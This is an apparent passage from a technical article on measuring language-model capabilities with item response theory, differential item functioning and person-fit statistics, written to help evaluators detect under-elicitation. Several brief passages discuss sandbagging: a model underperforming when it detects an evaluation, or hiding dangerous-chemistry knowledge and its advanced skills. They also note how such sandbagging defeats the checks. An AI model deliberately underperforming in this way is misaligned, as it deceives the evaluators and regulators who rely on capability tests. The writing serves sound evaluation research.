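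A weak procedure gives far less evidence. If q₁ is only 0.2 and q₀ is zero, one failure gives 0.32 bits and lowers the evaluator's probability that the model has the capability only from 50% to 44%. Even if capable models usually succeed, a failure is weak evidence when models without the capability succeed almost as often. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, as might happen with a lenient grader, five failures give 2.92 bits, less than one failure of the sharper procedure. The evaluator therefore needs reference models without the capability as well as models with it. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never publish the success rate on them.

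The formula also requires that attempts be independent. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each to the last reply, has made one attempt. A second attempt requires starting again with a different operator or random seed. The number of attempts an evaluator needs depends on the stakes. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and regards an unsafe release as a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs Λ₀ to be 0.01 or less. Two failures of the sharper procedure give 1/81 (about 0.012) and three give 1/729, so the regulator needs three.

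This all assumes that the reference model and the model under test respond to the procedure the same way. Kaur warns that q₁ will be too high if the model under test behaves differently when it detects an evaluation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a capable model would sandbag in every attempt. Five failures then have a probability of about 0.50 if the model is capable and 0.59 if it is not, so the evidence drops from 15.85 bits to about 0.24. A smaller mismatch can come from token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gain more from large budgets, so an old reference model might do well under a cap that limits a new model's performance.

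Evaluators should also keep earlier results for each item. *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that averages hide the details needed for diagnosis. If the archive records the item, condition and model version, an evaluator can rerun an old model and compare the results to check whether the test software has changed. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which covers more than 5,000 safety questions and 192 models, reports that IRT can also help detect unannounced changes a developer has made to a model.

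### Calibration with few, related models

Calibrating a test means estimating each item's difficulty and discrimination from the answers of many test-takers. An exam board may have thousands of candidates for 50 questions, whereas AI evaluators often have thousands of questions and a few dozen models.

Difficulty estimates are imprecise when few models answer an item. For example, take an item with b = 0 and a = 1, and N models whose abilities are known and spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If each model answers once, the estimated difficulty has a standard error of about 2.2/√N, which is 0.63 logits for 12 models, 0.22 for 100 and 0.07 for 1,000. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) studied 17 models that mark students' answers and tested how well its method recovered known values. The typical error was 0.5 for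 difficulty, close to what the formula gives for 17 models, but only about 0.03 for ability.

Ability estimates are much more accurate than item difficulty estimates because errors in the difficulties largely cancel across many items. The errors remain when an evaluator examines items one at a time. With a standard error of 0.5 logits, about 46 of every 1,000 sound items will appear more than one logit easier or harder than they are. A calibration that is good enough to rank models can therefore be too imprecise to identify faulty items.

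The number of models can also overstate the effective sample size, because many models are variants of one another. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, calibrated the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, on 1,000 models from a public leaderboard. These included 869 distinct models, which covered only 50 combinations of model family and size. If each combination counted as one test-taker, the standard error in the simple case would be 0.31 instead of 0.07. Paquin and Jain consider the redundancy harmless for item parameters, and when they calibrated two random halves of the models separately, the difficulties correlated at 0.992. But random halves share model families, so a quirk common to a family would affect both. Keeping each family within one half would be a stricter test.

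The largest study of these problems is *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026). It took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated response tables under three IRT models and compared four estimation tools across 18,000 conditions. Marginal maximum likelihood finds the item parameters that make the answers most probable, averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameters, and variational inference replaces that slow sampling with a simpler approximation. A pseudo-Siamese estimator uses paired neural networks. Classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while the tools that scale up could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few language models or their abilities were not normally distributed.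 The number of language models needed for reliable estimates therefore depends on the tool, the length of the benchmark and the spread of abilities.

Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, had similar trouble with real data from 2,211 models. The standard program mirt, which fits item parameters by an iterative form of maximum likelihood, converged on benchmarks of 541 and 756 items but not on the four with 1,192 or more. In their simulations, py-irt, which uses variational inference, was much less accurate. Their own algorithm ran 41 to 86 times as fast as the quickest alternative. They attribute mirt's failures to ill-conditioned data. IRT programs are sensitive to items that nearly every model gets right or wrong, so removing such items first might have helped.

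Sun and colleagues used only 12 models on most of their benchmarks. They ranked candidates by overall capability, took one from each interval of the ranking and added a few from the top and bottom. Each model answered each item up to 32 times. The estimated difficulties stayed stable when the researchers left out one model at a time, which is good evidence that no single model drove the results. However, this check could not detect a fault that all 12 shared.

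### Modelling repeated answers

Repeated runs produce counts, such as three right answers out of five. Takayama and Shimizu fit a single 2PL to these counts and to the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, where the evaluator can read it. For K right answers in R runs, the log-likelihood gains

K·log P + (R − K)·log(1 − P)

The same formula treats a reported probability as a fraction of a right answer, so 0.8 counts as K = 0.8 with R = 1. In simulations, adding models with probabilities improved the estimates of the item parameters more efficiently than adding models with only right-or-wrong answers. Adding right-or-wrong answers to a set of probabilities that was already precise could make the estimates worse, because the answers are noisier but the formula gives them the same weight. Many providers don't reveal probabilities, and a model that reasons before it answers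 has no single probability to use.

The two kinds of data also have to come from comparable conditions. When Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two public evaluations, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and Stanford's HELM, estimated abilities differed systematically between the two. Differences in elicitation may explain this, but the data format may also have contributed, because the leaderboard data were probabilities and the HELM data were right-or-wrong answers.

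Running the same models more times cannot substitute for testing more models. Suppose each model's training data or reaction to the prompt gives it a separate deviation on every item, with a standard deviation of one logit. With 12 models, an item's difficulty then has a standard error of about 0.29, however many times each model answers. A formula that treats 32 runs of each model as 384 independent answers would give 0.11. To avoid understating the uncertainty, Takayama and Shimizu treat all of one model's answers as a single unit when they calculate the uncertainty of item parameters, and all the answers to one item as a single unit when they calculate the uncertainty of abilities. They acknowledge that related models still break the assumption that the units are independent.

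### Fit and linking in ATLAS

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, had more than 3,000 models to work with for their system, ATLAS. They use a three-parameter model, P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)), where c is the chance of success by guessing, so that a 25% score from guessing on hard four-option questions is not counted as ability.

Before fitting, Li and colleagues discard items that more than 95% of models solve, items on which the answers hardly vary, and items whose results correlate below 0.1 with the total score. This suits an efficient test, but some of the discarded items can help detect under-elicitation. If every model fails an item, the parser may be broken. If a strong model fails an item that nearly all others solve, poor elicitation is a more likely cause than lack of ability. Such items can stay in the test even if the calibration leaves them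 out.

They then check the fit with M₂, a statistic that compares observed and predicted success rates on single items and on pairs of items. They use M₂ to calculate the RMSEA, a measure of average misfit. By the usual thresholds, a value below 0.05 is good, up to 0.08 is acceptable and above 0.10 is poor. ATLAS scored between 0.044 and 0.069 on its five benchmarks. MetaBench, an earlier reduced benchmark, scored 0.139 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Another, tinyBenchmarks, had values in the hundreds, which Li and colleagues attribute to trying to estimate up to 15 separate abilities from 395 models. Values that large suggest the calculation failed.

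Items may fail to elicit the models' full performance even when the RMSEA is good, because the 2PL can account for an even shift in performance without fitting any worse. A poor RMSEA may mean that the items measure more than one ability. Paquin and Jain found that a statistical model with separate abilities for STEM and other subjects predicted held-out MMLU answers better than one with a single ability, even though the two abilities correlated at 0.965. An evaluator who assumes a single ability might mistake a language model's weakness in one subject area for an elicitation fault.

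Fitting thousands of items at once is slow, so Li and colleagues divide them into subsets of at least 100 and calibrate each subset separately. Each subset then has its own zero and unit. Placing the subsets on one scale is called linking, and the models' abilities can be used to do it because every model took every item. Suppose those abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the main scale, but 0.2 and 1.2 on a second subset's scale. The conversion θ* = (θ − 0.2)/1.2 makes the means and standard deviations match. An item with a difficulty of 1.4 and a discrimination of 1 on the second scale then has a difficulty of 1.0 and a discrimination of 1.2 on the main one.

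Linking elicitation conditions this way would be a mistake. If the prompt used with the second subset lowered every model's performance by two logits, matching the means would hide the drop, so linking the conditions requires anchor items.

Once its items are calibrated, ATLAS can estimate ability from a short adaptive test. On HellaSwag, it used an average of 41 of the 5,600 items, and its estimates differed from the full-set estimates by 0.157 on average. A fault that affected all 5,600 items would not change this figure, because both estimates come from the same items.

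### The order of work and signs of trouble

The evaluator should fix the reference condition first, because it defines θ and because they may be tempted to redefine "proper" testing after seeing the scores. They should then choose the anchors and label items by possible fault, also before seeing any scores. Reference models should take the test before the model of interest does. If a capable reference model fails, the evaluator can repair the procedure with little effort, and nobody will mistake the failure for a finding about the new model.

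The evaluator first runs a small pilot on both the reference models and the new model to find out which settings matter. Dropping the settings that make no difference saves money, which can pay for more items of the kinds that do show a difference. In the main run, every model takes the fixed core several times under each remaining condition, in separate sessions, and the evaluator stores the full outputs.

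Calibration should use only answers from the reference condition. Including answers from poor conditions would build the shifts those conditions cause into the estimated item difficulties. If the item parameters are fixed beforehand, the shifts appear as departures from the expected results. When there are few models, such as a dozen, it is safer to assume that all items discriminate equally, as Sun and colleagues did, than to estimate each item's discrimination separately. The assumption reduces accuracy somewhat, but it prevents a chance pattern among the models from giving one item several times the weight of another.

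Some signs of a bad calibration appear in the software's output. For sampling methods, Sun and colleagues check the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares independent runs of the sampler and should be close to 1. Another sign is item difficulties far outside the range of the models' abilities. In Paquin and Jain's calibration, item difficulties run from −5.00 to 7.12, while model abilities run only from −2.02 to 3.14. A difficulty of 7 on that scale indicates little more than that almost every model failed the item, and its exact value depends heavily on the statistical assumptions.

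Other signs appear only when the evaluator repeats the calibration. If item difficulties shift by more than their standard errors when the evaluator removes one model family or changes the estimation tool, they are not ready to be used to find faulty items. If a standard error keeps halving each time the number of runs quadruples, while the set of models stays the same, the calibration is probably counting repeated answers as new test-takers. The most serious sign is a reference model whose estimated ability is far from its known ability, because the whole scale can be off by a constant even when all the other checks pass.

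## Finding items that behave differently

After calibrating a test, an evaluator looks for items on which poor elicitation lowers performance more than it does on others. Such items show differential item functioning (DIF). A gap in success rates between two groups does not establish DIF, because one group may be more able. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of detection methods, calls a gap that comes from ability "impact" and describes separating it from DIF as the central difficulty.

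The evaluator chooses two groups, matches their members on ability, and compares their success on one item at a time. If the matched groups succeed at different rates on an item, the evaluator removes it from the score used for matching and repeats the comparison. Finally, the evaluator corrects for the number of items tested and reports the size of each difference.

### Choosing and matching the groups

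Educational testers compare a reference group with a focal group that they suspect the item disadvantages. For language models, the reference group can be runs under the reference elicitation condition, and the focal group can be runs with the suspect prompt, token cap or scorer. The groups can also be model families, such as Llama and Qwen, if the evaluator suspects that a format suits some families better.

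Comparing one model across conditions gives much clearer evidence than comparing model families, because the model's ability stays the same when the condition changes, whereas two families differ in training data, knowledge and much else.

Evaluators usually match test-takers by total score, but this hides a shift common to all items when the groups are conditions, such as different prompts. If a bad prompt lowers performance on every item by one logit, each model's total falls, and the evaluator compares the model with weaker ones that had the good prompt. No item then appears to behave differently, so the shift goes undetected, as it does in a single response matrix. Evaluators can avoid this by matching on scores from the reference condition or by comparing each model with itself across conditions.

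Evaluators must also choose how many score bands, or strata, to use. In *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017), a study of a physics test, five bands left only a few women in the highest one, and the results depended strongly on the number of bands. A few dozen language models would fill two or three bands at most. Wide bands can hide differences in ability between the groups, but this matters less if the evaluator assigns models to conditions at random.

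### A Mantel-Haenszel example

The Mantel-Haenszel test combines the comparisons from all strata into one odds ratio. Suppose an evaluator ranks 80 models by their scores on anchor items under the reference condition and splits them into a low and a high stratum of 40 models each. Within each stratum, a random half gets the item under good elicitation and the other half under poor elicitation.

| Stratum | Good: right | Good: wrong | Poor: right | Poor: wrong |
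|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring | 12 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| High-scoring | 18 | 2 | 12 | 8 |

For each stratum, the evaluator multiplies "good, right" by "poor, wrong" and divides by the number of models in the stratum. This gives 12 × 14 / 40 = 4.2 for the low stratum and 18 × 8 / 40 = 3.6 for the high one. The opposite products are 8 × 6 / 40 = 1.2 and 2 × 12 / 40 = 0.6. The common odds ratio is the first sum divided by the second:

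α = (4.2 + 3.6) / (1.2 + 0.6) = 4.33

The natural logarithm of the odds ratio is 1.47, so poor elicitation lowers success on this item by an estimated 1.47 logits. A model with a 50% chance of success under the good condition would have about a 19% chance under the poor one. Because the matching scores come from the reference condition, the 1.47 logits include any loss shared by the whole test. The item shows DIF only if the anchor items, tested in the same way, lose less.

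To test whether the difference could be due to chance, the evaluator compares the 30 successes under good elicitation with the 24 expected if the conditions were equivalent. With the usual correction for small samples, the test statistic is 6.78, giving a p-value of about 0.009.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) reports such results on its delta scale, Δ = −2.35 ln α. Here Δ = −3.45, and the minus sign means that the item favours the reference group. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) gives the rule for classifying the result. DIF is negligible (category A) if |Δ| is less than 1 or Δ is not significantly different from zero. It is large (category C) if |Δ| is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. Otherwise, it is intermediate (category B).

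The standard error in the example is about 0.53 logits, or 1.24 delta units. The estimate is 1.97 standard errors above 1 delta unit, which is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the item falls into category C. But the 95% interval is 0.43 to 2.50 logits, with its lower end almost exactly at the boundary of negligible DIF. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 logits would require about 140 models in each cell instead of 20.

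Giving the same models the item under both conditions is more efficient. Each model then forms its own stratum, and the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio reduces to the ratio of two counts. Suppose 15 of 40 models are right only under good elicitation and three are right only under poor elicitation. The odds ratio is 15/3 = 5, or 1.61 logits. Models that gave the same result under both conditions do not affect it. McNemar's test uses the same two counts to test whether the difference could be due to chance. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) applies tests of this type to items in Chinese and English, to test whether language changes how often a model gives a valid answer. The paper does not call the result conventional DIF, because the analysis does not adjust for an underlying trait.

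An evaluator interested in one model can treat its repeated runs as the two groups. The result then applies only to that model, however many runs there are.

### Differences that vary with ability

Differential item functioning (DIF) is uniform if the item favours the same group at every level of ability, and non-uniform if the advantage switches from one group to the other as ability changes. Tests for non-uniform DIF also detect an advantage that grows or shrinks with ability without switching groups. A token cap could produce this pattern, because strong models that need a long solution lose most of their chance of success, while weak models that would have failed anyway lose little. The item then discriminates less between strong and weak models.

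The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss a difference that reverses direction between low-scoring and high-scoring models. If 18 of 20 high-scoring models in the example had succeeded under the poor condition and 12 of 20 under the good one, the common odds ratio would be (4.2 + 0.6) / (1.2 + 3.6) = 1, which indicates no difference.

Logistic regression can detect both patterns. For one item, with G = 0 for the reference condition and G = 1 for the suspect condition, the model is

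logit P = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

If β₃ is zero, −β₂ is the loss in logits at every ability; otherwise, the loss depends on ability. To test whether a term improves the fit by more than chance would, the evaluator fits the regression with and without it and runs a likelihood-ratio test. In the original example, the odds ratio is 3.5 in the low stratum and 6.0 in the high one, a difference of 0.54 logits with a standard error of 1.10. This is no evidence that the loss varies with ability, but 80 models are too few to detect anything but a very large variation.

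Whether a loss looks even also depends on the scale. SIBTEST, another common method, averages differences in success rates rather than comparing odds. Both strata in the example lose 30 percentage points, so the loss is even by this measure, although the odds ratios differ. A modified version, crossing SIBTEST, reverses the sign of the difference past the point where the advantage changes sides, so that differences in opposite directions do not cancel in the average.

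IRT-based methods estimate ability together with each item's difficulty and discrimination in each group. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) describes two of them. Lord's test checks whether an item's parameters differ between the groups, and Raju's test checks whether the area between the two groups' curves of success against ability differs from zero.

Under the 2PL, when only the difficulty differs, this area equals the difference in difficulty. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) proposes multiplying the area by the item's discrimination, which converts it to logits of success. The product is the difference in δ between the conditions, in the notation used here. An area of 0.5 is a loss of 0.25 logits on an item with a discrimination of 0.5, but 0.75 logits on an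 item with a discrimination of 1.5. With only a few dozen models, an evaluator can rarely estimate a separate discrimination for each condition, so Mantel-Haenszel or a simple logistic regression is the safer choice.

### Purifying the anchors

*Item Response Theory* (2021), a statistical review, points out that the Mantel-Haenszel procedure implicitly assumes that all items other than the one being tested are free of differential item functioning (DIF). If some of them have DIF, the matching score is wrong, and items without DIF can appear to have it.

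Suppose three items on a 20-item test are each 2 logits harder for one family of models than for other models. All items otherwise have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, and the family's models have θ = 1. The three faulty items lower the family's expected score from 14.6 to 13.2, so matching on total score pairs its models with unaffected models of θ = 0.67. The faulty items then seem 1.67 logits harder for the family, and the 17 sound items seem 0.33 logits easier. Purification removes the three items with the largest differences from the matching score and repeats the comparison. The match is now correct, and the estimates become 2 and 0.

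With eight faulty items, the first round makes the faulty items seem 1.19 logits harder and the sound ones 0.81 logits easier. Both differences are large on the ETS scale, so every item is flagged, and removing them all would leave no anchors. The evaluator should instead remove the most extreme items first, recalculate, and repeat until the set stops changing. Like robust scaling, purification fails when most items share the same fault.

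Purification works best when the faulty items are biased in the same direction. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, simulated 40 combinations of sample size, ability and pattern of DIF. Purification generally improved the results when all the DIF favoured one group. When the items' biases balanced out, the unpurified total score generally did slightly better. Purification therefore suits under-elicitation, which mostly lowers scores. Comparisons between model families are less predictable, since each family may have its own faults and memorised items.

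### False alarms and effect sizes

Testing 187 sound items at the 5% level wrongly flags about nine of them. For this reason, *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing organisation ACT, warns that when a test flags only about 5% of items, many of the flags may be errors.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of items tested. The evaluator then finds the largest k whose p-value is at or below this threshold and flags the first k items. With 187 items, a lone low p-value has to be below 0.00027 to be flagged, but if the procedure flags 90 items, the cut-off rises to 0.024.

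Chen and colleagues note that this kind of control covers only sound items flagged by mistake, and that missing faulty items matters more in some applications. This is true of choosing anchors, because leaving out a sound anchor does little harm, whereas including a faulty one biases every comparison. It therefore makes sense to drop an item from the anchor set on weak evidence, but to require stronger evidence before calling it defective.

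Statistical significance also depends on sample size, so evaluators need an effect size as well. Cichrová and colleagues compared the common measures in 1,008 simulated settings, with 1,000 datasets for each. In the largest samples, of 10,000 test-takers, the tests flagged up to 44% of sound items, but the effect sizes were correctly negligible. In samples of 200 or fewer, false alarms were rare, but about four in five of them had large estimated effects. Most studies of language models have sample sizes closer to the smaller ones, so a large estimate from a few dozen models is worth replicating before anyone rewrites the item.

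The categories are rough. The ETS measure classified about 59% of the items with uniform DIF correctly. A measure based on the improvement in the regression's fit classified only 27% correctly with its usual cut-offs, and 63% after Cichrová and colleagues recalculated them. Zwick (2012) found in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* that the strict rule for category C often detects few of the faulty items, even in large samples. The estimated shift in logits, with its standard error, is more informative than the category letter.

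### DIF between model families

DIF matters more to evaluators if it changes comparisons between models. Zheng and Yang (2026) tested whether it does in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, using five benchmarks: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), HellaSwag and WinoGrande (questions about what an ambiguous word refers to). The groups were five model families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi.

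Many public models are modified copies that the same person or company uploaded. Zheng and Yang therefore split the models into two halves, keeping all models from the same account together. They used one half to find items with little DIF and the other to compare rankings, then swapped the halves, so no model's score depended on items that models from its own account had helped to select.

Zheng and Yang matched the models on a statistical summary of their answers with between 8 and 128 dimensions, because matching on a single ability could have made a family's special strengths look like differential item functioning (DIF). They measured an item's DIF as the gap between the family it favoured most and the one it favoured least. After three rounds of purification, they kept the half of the items with the smallest gaps, weighted to preserve the benchmark's mix of subjects and difficulty.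 They drew 1,000 random subtests of the same length and mix for comparison.

Overall rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.900 to 0.948 between the full benchmarks and their low-DIF halves. But models from different families often switched places when their scores on the full benchmark were within one percentage point. On four benchmarks, 30.9% to 47.1% of these pairs reversed order, 16.9 to 28.6 percentage points more than with the typical random subtest. The highest rate was on MMLU-Pro, where a narrow lead on the full benchmark predicts which model leads on the low-DIF items little better than chance.

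WinoGrande was the exception. A third of its close pairs reversed, but just as many reversed on random subtests, which suggests that narrow leads on the benchmark depend on the choice of items, whether or not those items show differential item functioning (DIF).

The size of the effect depends on the method. When Zheng and Yang replaced their approximation with a directly fitted logistic model, the excess on the four benchmarks fell to between 7.5 and 23.1 points. Part of the excess was not due to differences between families, because close pairs within one family reversed about 10 points more often than with random subtests. The excess was 6.7 to 18.0 points higher for pairs from different families.

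No family gained consistently from the low-DIF items, so the results do not show that benchmarks favour one developer. They also do not show that the low-DIF ranking is more accurate. Zheng and Yang measured each family's effect relative to the average family, so their method could not detect a prompt that hurt all five equally.

The flagged items were at least partly the same in both halves of the data. Of the 20% of items with the most DIF in one half, 31.5% to 38.5% were also in the top 20% in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. To look for a reason, Zheng and Yang paired 250 consistently flagged items with similar unflagged ones and had two language models label the content of each item without being told which were flagged. None of the ten yes-or-no features chosen in advance reliably distinguished the flagged items. A finer feature might, but the study did not identify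 the cause.

### DIF between languages

Translating a test changes the condition while the models stay the same. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* covers 102 models on MGSM, a set of school-level mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 on a version of MMLU in seven. All models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. The researchers fitted a Rasch model in each language, used anchor items to place each language on the same scale as English, and then tested whether the difficulty of each remaining item had shifted. They kept the expected false discovery rate to 5% with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

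On average, 48.3% of the MGSM items tested showed significant DIF relative to English, and the mean shift was 1.14 logits in absolute value. On MMLU the figures were 31.8% and 1.50 logits. With about 100 models, sampling error alone would create an apparent shift of roughly a quarter of a logit on a well-targeted item, so noise explains only a small part of these shifts. Among flagged items on both benchmarks, the shift would change a model's 50% chance of success by about 38 percentage points.

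On MMLU, the researchers flagged 21% of items in Spanish but 69% in Swahili, where the mean shift was 2.67 logits. A single correction for all translated tests would therefore be far too large for some languages or far too small for others.

The 48.3% figure covers only 187 of the 250 items. The other 63 were the anchors, and if none of them shifted, about 36% of the whole benchmark shows DIF. The researchers chose the anchors for their stable difficulty ranks, which do not guarantee that none of them shifted. On MMLU, science items kept their difficulty order across languages better than other items, yet the STEM subjects had the highest share of flagged items, at 45%.

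These shifts also aren't necessarily under-elicitation. A clumsy translation may stop a model from using mathematics it knows, which is under-elicitation. But a model that reads Telugu poorly lacks an ability that the Telugu version requires. Whether that ability belongs to θ depends on the reference condition. If the evaluator wants to know how well a model does mathematics when it understands the question, poor Telugu hides its mathematical ability. But the test should also measure how well the model reads Telugu if it will work for Telugu speakers.

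### Other explanations for a flag

Items can also behave differently for groups tested in the same language. Maeda and Lu studied 42,180 English and mathematics items from American school tests. They trained language models to predict each item's differential item functioning (DIF) from its text, then calculated which words most affected the predictions. The predictions explained 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys, and 4% to 20% for seven other pairs of groups.

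Many of the influential words came from the syllabus, such as "summarize", "narrator" and "inference", which favoured girls, and "decay", "rounded" and "nearest", which favoured boys. Maeda and Lu conclude that many such words reflect minor subdomains that the test is supposed to cover. For example, girls may write better than boys with the same total score, and writing items get flagged because they are a small part of the test. A language model that is good at algebra and weak at geometry would produce the same pattern on a test made up mostly of algebra.

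This evidence is limited because Maeda and Lu inferred the subdomains by reading lists of words, and the influence of individual words correlated at only 0.60 between two versions of their model with different random seeds. A word can also be a proxy for something else in the item, so deleting it might not remove the DIF. Still, the item writers had followed guidelines meant to keep out irrelevant obstacles, so real differences in skill are a plausible source of much of the remaining DIF.

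Memorisation is a third possibility. If an item was in the training data for Qwen models but not for Llama models, an evaluator could "repair" it even though it worked properly for the Llama models, and credit them with ability they don't have.

Models may also differ in which answers they prefer. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* reports an extreme case from Web of Lies, a BIG-Bench Hard task with yes-or-no questions about who is telling the truth. One model got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Another showed the opposite pattern. A program that always printed the same word would produce the same results, so the items these models got right are as uninformative about their reasoning as the ones they got wrong.

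The scoring method can strengthen such patterns. In a second experiment, the researchers gave 18 models identical multiple-choice prompts and scored either the letter of each option or its full text. When they scored by letter, the models' successes were more closely tied to which option was correct. An evaluator who sees DIF between items with different correct letters should therefore consider that the scoring method, as well as the models, may contribute to it.

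### Evidence that separates the explanations

Using conditions as groups rules out several explanations for a gap in performance. A model doesn't lose its knowledge of geometry when the prompt changes, so a gap between two prompts is unlikely to come from missing knowledge of geometry. The other explanations become possible again only if the second condition changes what the task requires. A translation requires another language, a tool requires skill in using it, and a rewording may stop a model from recalling a memorised answer. When the groups are model families, all of the explanations remain possible.

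For a flagged item, the evaluator can change one thing at a time and see whether the gap follows it.

| Explanation | Change to make | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Under-elicitation | Repair the suspected prompt, cap or scorer | The gap closes on the same items |
| A second ability | Test the skill with new items in another format | The gap remains |
| Memorisation | Use paraphrases or newly written questions of equal difficulty | The favoured models lose their advantage |
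| Answer preference | Reorder the options, or reverse the question so that "No" becomes correct | The advantage follows the letter or word |
| Chance or bad anchors | Repeat with fresh runs and different anchors | The flag disappears |

Saved outputs can settle some cases without another run. If the output contains the right number but the scorer marked it wrong, the error is in the parser. If the output stops mid-calculation at the token limit, the limit is the likely cause, although the model might have failed anyway.

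A skill and an answer format often occur together, so the evaluator has to test them separately. If a model does badly on questions with numerical answers, it may be weak at arithmetic, or the parser may reject digits. The evaluator can ask for the same calculations in multiple-choice form, and can also ask history questions whose answers are years. Poor scores on only the history questions suggest a problem with the parser, while poor scores on only the multiple-choice arithmetic suggest weak arithmetic. If the model scores poorly on both, both explanations may be true.

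Adding a statistical term for the suspected cause is a poor substitute for these experiments. The LSIRM researchers estimated each model's tendency to do better on particular answer letters and removed it from the letter-based scores. If this had undone the effect of the scoring method, the new ranking should have moved closer to the one based on the options' full text. Instead, the correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.98 to 0.88 for 17 of the models. Full-text scoring does not give the true ranking either, but the result shows that adjusting for a letter preference is not equivalent to changing the scoring method.

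Most of the checks in the table can fail if a model is sandbagging. A model that deliberately fails questions about dangerous chemistry may do so whatever the prompt, format or wording, and it will then look as if it lacks the knowledge. Success after a little training on unrelated chemistry would again be evidence of hidden ability, but continued failure would be only weak evidence that the ability is missing, because the training may not have removed the model's tendency to underperform.

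## Finding models whose answer patterns do not fit

In person-fit analysis, an evaluator checks whether one model's pattern of right and wrong answers is plausible for a model of its estimated ability. In DIF analysis, the evaluator instead compares groups of models on one item at a time. Person-fit analysis requires only calibrated items and the model's row of the response matrix, so an evaluator can use it on a model that has taken the test once under one condition.

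Psychometricians developed person-fit statistics to detect exam scores that misrepresent the candidate. *Appropriateness Measurement with Polychotomous Item Response Models and Standardized Indices* (Drasgow, Levine and Williams, 1984) lists reasons why a score may be too low. A candidate may write a block of answers one space out of line, interpret very easy questions too creatively, or take the test in an unfamiliar language. Such candidates often get easy questions wrong and hard ones right. The simplest person-fit statistics count Guttman errors, which are pairs of items where the candidate gets the easier one wrong and the harder one right.

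### The l_z statistic

A count of Guttman errors ignores how much easier one item is than the other. The l_z statistic takes this into account by using the probabilities from the IRT model. It starts from the log-likelihood of the answers,

l = Σ [X_j log P_j + (1 − X_j) log(1 − P_j)]

where X_j is 1 if the model gets item j right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and P_j is the 2PL probability of a right answer. The further l is below zero, the less probable the answers are.

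The raw value of l is hard to interpret because its normal level depends on ability. On the 85-item verbal section of an American college entrance exam, Drasgow and colleagues found that l averaged about −36 for the weakest candidates, −42 for those with an ability near −1, and −30 for the strongest. A value of −42 is therefore ordinary for a candidate with an ability near −1 but quite low for one of the strongest.

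They solved this by subtracting the expected value of l and dividing by its standard deviation. Replacing each X_j with P_j gives the expected value, and after the subtraction the terms combine into

l − E(l) = Σ (X_j − P_j) log[P_j / (1 − P_j)] = Σ (X_j − P_j) a_j(θ − b_j)

The last step uses the fact that the log-odds of success under the 2PL are a_j(θ − b_j). Each X_j has a variance of P_j(1 − P_j), and local independence allows us to add the variances, so

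l_z = Σ (X_j − P_j) a_j(θ − b_j) / √[Σ P_j(1 − P_j) a_j²(θ − b_j)²]

l_z falls sharply when a model fails an item far below its ability or solves one far above it. An item whose difficulty is close to θ contributes almost nothing, because neither result would be surprising. If θ is known and the test is long, l_z approximately follows the standard normal distribution. Evaluators usually treat only low values as misfit, and a cut-off of −1.645 should wrongly flag 5% of normal test-takers.

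### Faults that l_z catches and misses

Suppose a test has ten easy items (b = −1) and ten hard items (b = 1), all with a discrimination of 1. A fully elicited model with θ = 1 has an 88% chance of answering each easy item correctly and a 50% chance on each hard one. The table shows the effect of a fault that lowers the model's logit by 3 on some items. Counts of right answers are rounded expected values, and l_z uses the maximum likelihood estimate of θ.

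| Items affected | Easy items right | Hard items right | Estimated θ | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | 1.05 | +0.1 |
| The easy items | 3 | 5 | −0.51 | −3.2 |
| The hard items | 9 | 0 | −0.25 | +2.2 |
| Half of each kind | 6 | 3 | −0.25 | −0.8 |
| All | 3 | 0 | −2.07 | +0.4 |

When the fault affects the easy items, the ability estimate falls to −0.51. At that ability, the 2PL predicts 6.2 successes on the easy items and 1.8 on the hard ones, but the model has 3 on the easy items and 5 on the hard ones. The log-likelihood is −17.8. Its expected value is −11.4, with a standard deviation of 1.99, so l_z is −3.2 and the evaluator flags the model.

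When the fault affects the hard items, the estimate is still 1.25 logits too low, but l_z is +2.2 and the model passes. Its answers are more orderly than the 2PL predicts, since it solves nearly all the easy items and none of the hard ones. A token cap could cause this pattern, as could a model hiding only its most advanced skills.

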